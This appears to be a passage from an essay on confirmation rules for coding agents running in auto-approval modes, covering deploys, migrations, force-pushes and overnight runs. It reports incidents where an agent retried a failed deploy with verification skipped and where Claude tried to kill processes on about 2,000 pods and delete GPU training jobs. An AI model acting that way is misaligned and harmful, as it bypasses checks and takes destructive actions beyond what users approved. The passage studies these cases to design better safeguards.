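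A developer's explicit request is enough for a production deployment, but a schema migration may still need confirmation. If the developer types "deploy release 4.2 to production", the agent should send it through the team's normal rollout without asking again. If the developer types "drop the unused `gift_note` column in production", the agent should first count the notes in the column. If it finds 12,000, the developer was probably wrong that the column is unused, and the agent should report the number and ask. If the column is empty and no running code refers to it, the agent can drop it without asking.

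### A shared branch with one active user

Suppose the developer and a colleague both worked on the `checkout` branch over the summer. The colleague moved to another project in September, and only the developer has pushed since. The agent has now rebased the branch and needs to force-push it.

An agent that treats the branch as shared may refuse harmless cleanup. If it treats the branch as private, it assumes that a colleague who stopped committing to it also stopped using it. But the colleague might have unpushed work based on the old history, and a test server might still deploy from the branch.

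The agent can deal with most of this uncertainty itself:

1. It fetches the branch and checks that every commit on the server, including the colleague's old ones, has a copy in the rebased history.
2. It pushes the old version to a new branch, perhaps called `checkout-before-rebase`.
3. It force-pushes with a lease that names the commit it has just inspected.

If the colleague comes back and pushes in the meantime, Git rejects the force-push. Otherwise all the changes survive, and anyone whose local copy no longer matches can find the old history by name. The agent should therefore make the push recoverable and then proceed. If even one commit has no copy, the branch still counts as shared, and the agent should bring that commit in before it pushes.

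In auto mode, Claude Code would still block this force-push until the developer specifically asked for it, which takes one message. A team that rebases often can write a standing exception for the branches where it accepts force-pushes.

### A named release that fails its check

Suppose the developer asks for release 4.2 by name, and one of the deploy command's checks fails. In the case from Anthropic's incident log, the agent retried with an option that skips verification.

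If a developer has to name what makes an action dangerous in order to approve it, their earlier request no longer counts as approval once a check fails, because the danger is now the failed check, which they didn't mention. The agent should refuse to skip the check.

If the check timed out, the agent can run it again. If the check found a real fault, the agent can write a fix, but the developer approved only release 4.2, and the fix adds code that nobody has read. The agent should put the corrected version on a preview and confirm with the developer before releasing it.

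In an emergency, however, the developer may reasonably type "skip the payment test and deploy". The agent should say what the test covers and then deploy, provided the team lets this developer skip it. If the check failed because a colleague's approval was missing, the developer's instruction can't replace that approval.

### A migration with an unknown target

Suppose the configuration file in the checkout example gives the database's address as `db-7f3a.internal` and doesn't indicate whether the database is a test copy or the live one.

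An agent can inspect a database without changing anything. This will often show that the database is in use, but rarely that nobody needs it. If the newest order is four minutes old, the database is almost certainly live. If the newest order is ten hours old, the database could be a copy from last night's backup or the live database of a small shop that sells nothing overnight.

Asking who created the database is more reliable. Sundarani's exception for throwaway databases works because the agent made them for the task and knows that nothing else depends on them. Anthropic's auto mode has a similar rule for other resources. By default, Claude may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, but it generally may not delete a database or other stateful resource it didn't create until the user names it.

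The agent should refuse to run the migration on `db-7f3a`, even if it only adds a column, because adding a column to a busy live table can still make other queries wait. The agent can test the change on a new throwaway database, then ask the developer which database `db-7f3a` is. That question is probably better than "Run this migration?" because a tired user can't answer it with an automatic yes.

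Auto mode's other instructions nudge Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, which makes such a question less likely. Claude still asks when the user's prompt explicitly relies on it to ask, so a team can add an instruction to ask about any database Claude can't identify.

### An overnight run with nobody to ask

When nobody is available to confirm an operation that needs confirmation, the agent should wait until someone is. It shouldn't treat silence as approval, because an unattended mistake can be very large. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

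Waiting for confirmation does the least harm when an agent's overnight work ends in a proposal. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m., producing three pull requests. A pull request doesn't change the main branch until somebody merges it, so Zhou could leave the important decisions until morning.

An unattended Claude Code run keeps working after repeated refusals, but OpenAI says Codex's Auto-review aborts the current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex run could therefore stop at midnight because one step kept being refused, which is safe but loses the team the rest of the night's work.

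Users can avoid much of the waiting by asking the agent, before they leave, to list every force-push, migration and deployment it expects to need. They can then approve or refuse each one. The agent should still not run an approved operation if the facts have changed since the approval, for instance because a colleague has pushed to the branch.

Sometimes there is somebody to ask. Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a prototype that approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. A team could send sensitive actions to its on-call engineer. An engineer woken at night is unlikely to review commands well, so waking one makes sense only when waiting would do harm.

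If a release starts failing overnight, ideally the pipeline rolls it back without involving the agent. If the pipeline can't, the agent may restore the previous version, provided the user agreed to that beforehand and no migration has made the old code unusable.

### Whether the list will keep growing

One could object that a list of exceptions to blanket approval will grow until the approval means nothing. Vendors have a reason to add a rule after each incident but rarely have a reason to remove one.

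Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode blocks by default has grown. When auto mode launched in March, Anthropic described "more than twenty" default block rules, and its current documentation lists about 45 kinds of blocked action. The two counts may not use the same units, and Anthropic relaxed at least one rule in between, the one on pushes to the main branch. OpenDev's list is shorter but broader, since it covers killing any process and commenting on any issue.

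More rules don't necessarily mean more interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use of Auto-review with a sample of 10,000 actions:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would stop for its user about once a week. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default.

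Both figures come from vendors, and a guard may interrupt rarely because it misses actions it should stop. OpenAI's reviewer let through almost 10% of the overeager actions in its synthetic tests. A team that works mainly on production systems will probably see more prompts than OpenAI's sample suggests. Still, an agent can do most of its work without asking, even with a long list of rare operations to confirm, because nearly everything it does is reading, editing and testing.

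Applying the four questions also removes some operations from the list. An agent doesn't need permission to kill a test server it started, reset a clean worktree, or empty a database it created ten minutes ago, though a list based on command names would include all three.

When the same confirmation prompt keeps appearing, the team should usually change the agent's environment. If too many mundane actions need review, OpenAI advises Codex users to "fix the boundary first", for example by adding a scratch folder where the agent may write. A separate worktree or a test database also helps, because it removes the risk along with the prompt. Before requiring confirmation for another operation, a team could ask someone to describe a loss it might cause that the agent couldn't reverse, no safeguard would limit and the user hadn't agreed to.

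An "approve everything" setting does mislead users if some actions still need approval. Users who want no exceptions can run the agent without prompts in a container that has no credentials and nothing worth keeping. Elsewhere, when a user turns prompts off, the software could list the actions that will still need approval. Claude Code has a command, `claude auto-mode defaults`, that prints auto mode's rules, but few people are likely to run it before leaving an agent to work overnight.
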